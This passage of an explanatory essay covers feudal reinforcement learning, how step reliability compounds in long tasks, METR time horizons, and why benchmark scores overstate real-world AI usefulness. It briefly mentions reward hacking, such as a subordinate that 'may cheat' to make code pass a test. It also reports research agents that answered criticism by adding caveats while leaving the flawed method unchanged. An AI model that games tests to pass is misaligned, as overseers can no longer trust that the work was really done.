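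Under Dayan and Hinton's main rule, *reward hiding*, a manager rewards a subordinate for completing its assigned task, whether or not the larger task succeeds. If the head cook tells an assistant to slice onions for a soup, the assistant gets the reward for slicing them well, even if soup was a bad choice. If the assistant doesn't slice the onions and the guests prefer the soup without them, the assistant gets no reward.

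Like rewards for progress, reward hiding gives a beginner something to learn from. The lower managers can become good at moving around the maze before the system has found the goal, because they can learn even from mistaken commands. A higher manager updates its estimate of a command only if all the levels below did as they were told, since otherwise the result is not evidence about that command.

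A second rule, *information hiding*, limits what each manager knows. A subordinate knows its own task but not the task its manager was given. A higher manager knows whether its command succeeded and at what cost, but not how the levels below carried it out. Each manager also sees the agent's position only as precisely as it needs to. Each manager therefore has far fewer situations to learn about.

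Dayan and Hinton compared the program with ordinary Q-learning in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, regularly measuring the average number of steps to the goal from all starting points. The feudal program was slower at first, because the lower managers wasted many moves learning what the commands meant and which ones were impossible. Later it improved much faster than ordinary Q-learning, because the higher managers could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze and have it search there.

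Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal. The feudal program was slow to stop searching in the old place, but once it did, it could explore efficiently because its lower managers had already learned to navigate the maze. In tests with mazes of different sizes, it overtook ordinary Q-learning sooner when the task was more complex. Dayan and Hinton advise caution about these comparisons because they made little effort to find the best settings for either program.

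They also report several failures. Most of the moves the program learned were right, but it made mistakes on one side of a barrier. From one square, it went north when south would have been better, which they attribute to how they had divided the maze. Lower managers had to learn to obey every possible command, including useless ones. A subordinate with information about the larger task could sometimes have taken a short cut, but information hiding prevented this. More seriously, a high manager may receive so little detail that it can't distinguish two situations that need different commands, which can make a problem impossible to solve.

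Dietterich adds that his own method does better on the feudal maze task. In feudal learning, a manager chooses a command using only what it has learned at its own level. In his method, the manager also uses the lower levels' estimates of how much effort the command will take. The lower levels can therefore keep their own tasks and still pass useful information upwards.

Feudal learning implies that an agent should be rewarded for success at the level where it makes its choices. A subordinate that can't choose the larger task, and may not even know what it is, learns the most from being judged on its own task. The manager that chose that task should be judged on whether it helped with the larger one. Reward hiding therefore doesn't assume that success at the smaller task brings success at the larger one.

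But the manager has to specify the task well. A subordinate told only to leave the room will use the near door, and one told to make code pass a test may cheat. The two-door problem can arise in the feudal maze too, because a command such as "south" doesn't specify the square where the agent should enter the next area. If it matters how a task ends, the manager has to include that in the command, for example by asking the subordinate to leave by the far door. The subordinate then doesn't need to know the rest of the larger task.

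By this rule, the host should pay the cook for the failed dinner in full if the host chose the three dishes, their order and their times, and the cook did exactly as asked. The host should have asked what the guest of honour eats. If the host asked only for a good evening and left the menu to the cook, the cook was also the manager, so the pay should depend on how the evening went.

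## How small successes add up in long tasks

A host can pay each assistant for doing an assigned job well and still not know how often the dinner will succeed. Each assistant may nearly always do the job properly, but a dinner involves many jobs, and one bad mistake may spoil it.

### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A worker who succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete the whole task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A worker who succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time will complete it about 90% of the time, more than twice as often. It would be hard to tell the two workers apart by watching only a few steps.

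| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success, a worker has to make about a tenth as many mistakes per step.

The other way to improve is to catch mistakes. If a worker with 99% reliability notices 90% of failed steps and tries each of those once more, a step succeeds with probability

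0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99891

and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. Checking therefore helps this worker almost as much as becoming ten times as careful. If the worker notices only half of the failed steps, the figure is 60%. The calculation assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is reasonable for a slip of the hand but not for a misunderstanding.

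The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If all the failures fell on the same attempts, for example because a power cut ruined every step at once, a worker with 99% reliability per step would finish a 100-step task 99% of the time. If instead every attempt failed at exactly one step, with the failures spread evenly over the 100 steps, the same worker would never finish. So a worker with 99% reliability per step could finish the task anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the worker would finish between 90% and 99.9% of the time, however the failures are related, because 100 risks of 0.1% add up to at most 10%.

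### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* has a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches with 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus answers, the unfinished watch falls apart, and Tempus has to start again. *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016) explains that Hora builds groups of about ten parts that hold together when she puts them down. The University of Colorado's *Chapter 8*, a set of notes on the essay, counts 111 groups: 100 groups of ten parts, ten larger groups made from those, and the watch itself.

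Let p be the chance of a phone call each time a watchmaker adds a piece. The average number of additions needed to get n in a row without a call is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

For Tempus, n is 1,000. For Hora, n is 10, and she has to do it 111 times.

| Chance of a call per piece | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
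| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |

With a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Tempus finishes only about four of every 100,000 watches he starts, and Hora is about 2,000 times as productive. Simon put the figure at 4,000. According to course notes at MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch found that his calculation was wrong, but his intuition was good because he was off by only a factor of two.

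Hora is no better than Tempus at adding a piece, and customers phone her just as often. If they phoned less than about once every 5,000 pieces, Tempus would be slightly faster, because Hora also has to join her groups together. Her advantage comes from finishing groups that a later interruption can't undo. A writer who saves each chapter has the same advantage over one who would lose the whole book if the computer crashed.

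A finished group can still contain a mistake. If Hora puts a bent spring into one, the group will hold together, but the fault will end up in the watch. To catch such mistakes, she would have to check each group with a test that detects the faults that matter for the watch.

### Measuring how long a task an AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures success at long tasks with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works on it. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

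METR mostly uses tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is a half.

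METR wants long tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as fixing a complex program in which each repair reveals a new fault. Such tasks test more than whether an agent can keep succeeding at separate small jobs. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. METR's latest update, from November 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish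 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, while *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year.

The horizons are much less certain than their growth. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these are estimates. Correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic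 error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. A radioactive atom similarly has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If an agent gets through a task of length h half the time, it gets through two such stretches a quarter of the time and three an eighth of the time. In general,

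success rate = 2^(−t/h)

To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, set the success rate to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to three and a half minutes.

GPT-5's results fit this poorly. A third of its 50% horizon would be about 44 minutes, but tdo gives its measured 80% horizon as 25 minutes.

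In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model and usually around 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37. The table gives the resulting success rates for three agents with the same 50% horizon.

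| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon instead of 32%. For GPT-5 that would be 21 minutes, much closer to the measured 25. Newer models have longer horizons because their risk of failure is lower throughout a task, while their k has hardly changed.

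Nobody knows which curve is right for very reliable performance. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. Ord leans towards the shorter estimate because he finds Hamilton's curve more plausible before considering the data. For work where one failure in a hundred is too many, the length of task to give an agent is therefore very uncertain.

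### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling risk of failure might mean that agents improve as they get further into a task, but it could also appear if no agent improved. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 98%. After 100 steps, the agent has not failed in 90% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. If the overall failure rate stayed constant, 27% of tasks would survive 200 steps. Instead, 42% do, because by then nearly all the surviving tasks are easy ones.

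Some evidence supports a mixture like this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate of about a half therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than an even chance of success on each one. A second attempt may help when the agent had bad luck, but it is unlikely to help with a task the agent fails every time.

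The length of a task is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it was nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that took people two to four hours, but on about half of those that took four to sixteen. If the risk of failure per human minute were constant, this could happen only by chance. The longer tasks may have suited the model better.

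### Winning a level without understanding the game

So far, success at a step has meant doing something that really helps, but an agent can also pass a step in a way that doesn't prepare it for the next one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models playing the foundation's unfamiliar video games. On the private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, although GPT-6 Astra later scored almost 100% with a different setup.

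ARC Prize wrote down the correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding programs compare it with the models' reasoning at each step. A person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 doesn't normally reveal its reasoning, so ARC Prize reran it in a mode that made it describe its thinking. The analysis doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how common they are.

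In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions. Its hypothesis that clicking teleported the active character was wrong, but the level could be completed anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things. Opus's new hypothesis was that clicking each target would fill it, and it never recovered. Its score for the whole game was 2.04%.

A correct theory wasn't always enough either. In ar25, Opus worked out by its fourth step that movements were mirrored, and it used that rule to win the first level. On the second level it discovered the new rule, that the player could move the axis of the mirror, but then started following imaginary rules about punching holes. It scored 0.15%. In a third game, cd82, Opus noticed within six steps that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to produce the target picture.

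If Opus had been scored on discovering what each action does, it would have rightly earned credit in both ar25 and cd82. In ka59, however, Opus completed the first level without understanding what clicking did.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The same problem arises when teachers mark work on fractions. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The method also works for 19/95, but it turns 13/35 into 1/5, which is wrong. If the questions happened to suit the method, an examiner who looked only at the answers could give full marks to a pupil whose every step was invalid.

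A score can overstate how well a model reasons even when few of its correct answers are lucky. For example, a model might reason correctly on 60 of 100 problems and get all of those right, then make a serious mistake on each of the other 40 but still get 10 right. Its score is 70, and one in seven of its correct answers comes from faulty reasoning. If each problem had a second part that needed the correct method, the model would solve only 60, which is 10 fewer than its original score.

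A proof-checking program accepts a formal proof if and only if every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, so a single invalid step makes the whole proof fail. But the program can't check whether the mathematician wrote down the theorem they meant to prove, so a valid proof can still fail to achieve the mathematician's broader goal.

Faulty steps are harmless in many practical tasks if the agent corrects them. A programmer may run a program that crashes ten times before it works. Counting the crashes would make the programmer look unreliable, even though they help find the fault. A wrong step that led to a right answer is worth criticising when the agent would rely on it again, as Opus did in ka59.

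### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests check what a program does on certain inputs, while the people who maintain the program also care whether they can read it and change it later. SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, uses such tests to grade AI models' changes to code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If a model passed the tests on 80% of problems and maintainers rejected half of those changes, they would accept its work on 40% of the problems.

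Unlike the reward hacking described earlier, these changes may do exactly what the tests require, but the tests don't cover everything the maintainers want. METR likewise reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program marks it. Human reviewers can also be fussy or inconsistent, so a rejected change isn't always useless. Even so, a team that has to rewrite half of the changes that pass the tests saves less time than the test scores suggest.

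Producing more code also doesn't bring a proportional increase in finished software. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and the other half deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing three times as fast, each release takes 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 as long as before, so the team can make 50% more releases. Even if writing took no time, the number of releases would only double. The gain would be smaller if faster writing left the team with more code to review.

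### Good engineering and rejected research

Research makes the gap wider, because part of the job is deciding which steps to take. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers knew the questions well enough to judge the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

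Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, and web access. The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent found and fixed the cause. The researchers had to step in for only one technical problem, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

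But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the study of changed data, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent may have run every experiment correctly, but a few failures couldn't support such a general conclusion. In the other study, the agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

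Catching mistakes wasn't enough to fix the papers. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the data or the method. The hundred-step calculation treated each retry as a fresh attempt with a 99% chance of success, which doesn't describe these revisions because the agents kept changing the wording when the fault was in the design.

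Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them and had already chosen their own approaches. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, and nearly all the same failures appeared. The original authors also found some minor results interesting and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents seem to have been weakest at judging how much evidence was enough and when to abandon an approach, skills that a test made up of well-specified engineering steps would not have measured.

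### Predicting the whole from scores on the parts

More recent models still perform unevenly on such work. In one task in METR's November update, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

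*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, it finds horizons of about 16 minutes for tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, since Naam worked out the METR horizons from other benchmark scores instead of measuring them. Staff may also assign tasks that nobody could do, and if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Still, the gap is large enough to show that success on clean, checkable tasks is a poor guide to the length of messy tasks an agent can finish reliably.

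An average success rate across different kinds of steps can also hide the kind that limits the whole task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's agents help with its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents complete 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). These rates average 52%, but a project that needed one task of each kind would succeed only about 20% of the time if the results were independent, and at most 25% of the time however they were related.

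That upper limit holds for any task with a step that the agent can't skip or repeat, because the agent can't complete the task more often than it completes that step. A low score on such a step is therefore strong evidence that the agent will fail at the whole task. High scores on all the known steps are weaker evidence that it will succeed, because different steps may fail on different attempts, or the task may also need something else, such as choosing a good question. A low score matters less when the agent can try again or find another route, as the agents did when their rented machines kept crashing.
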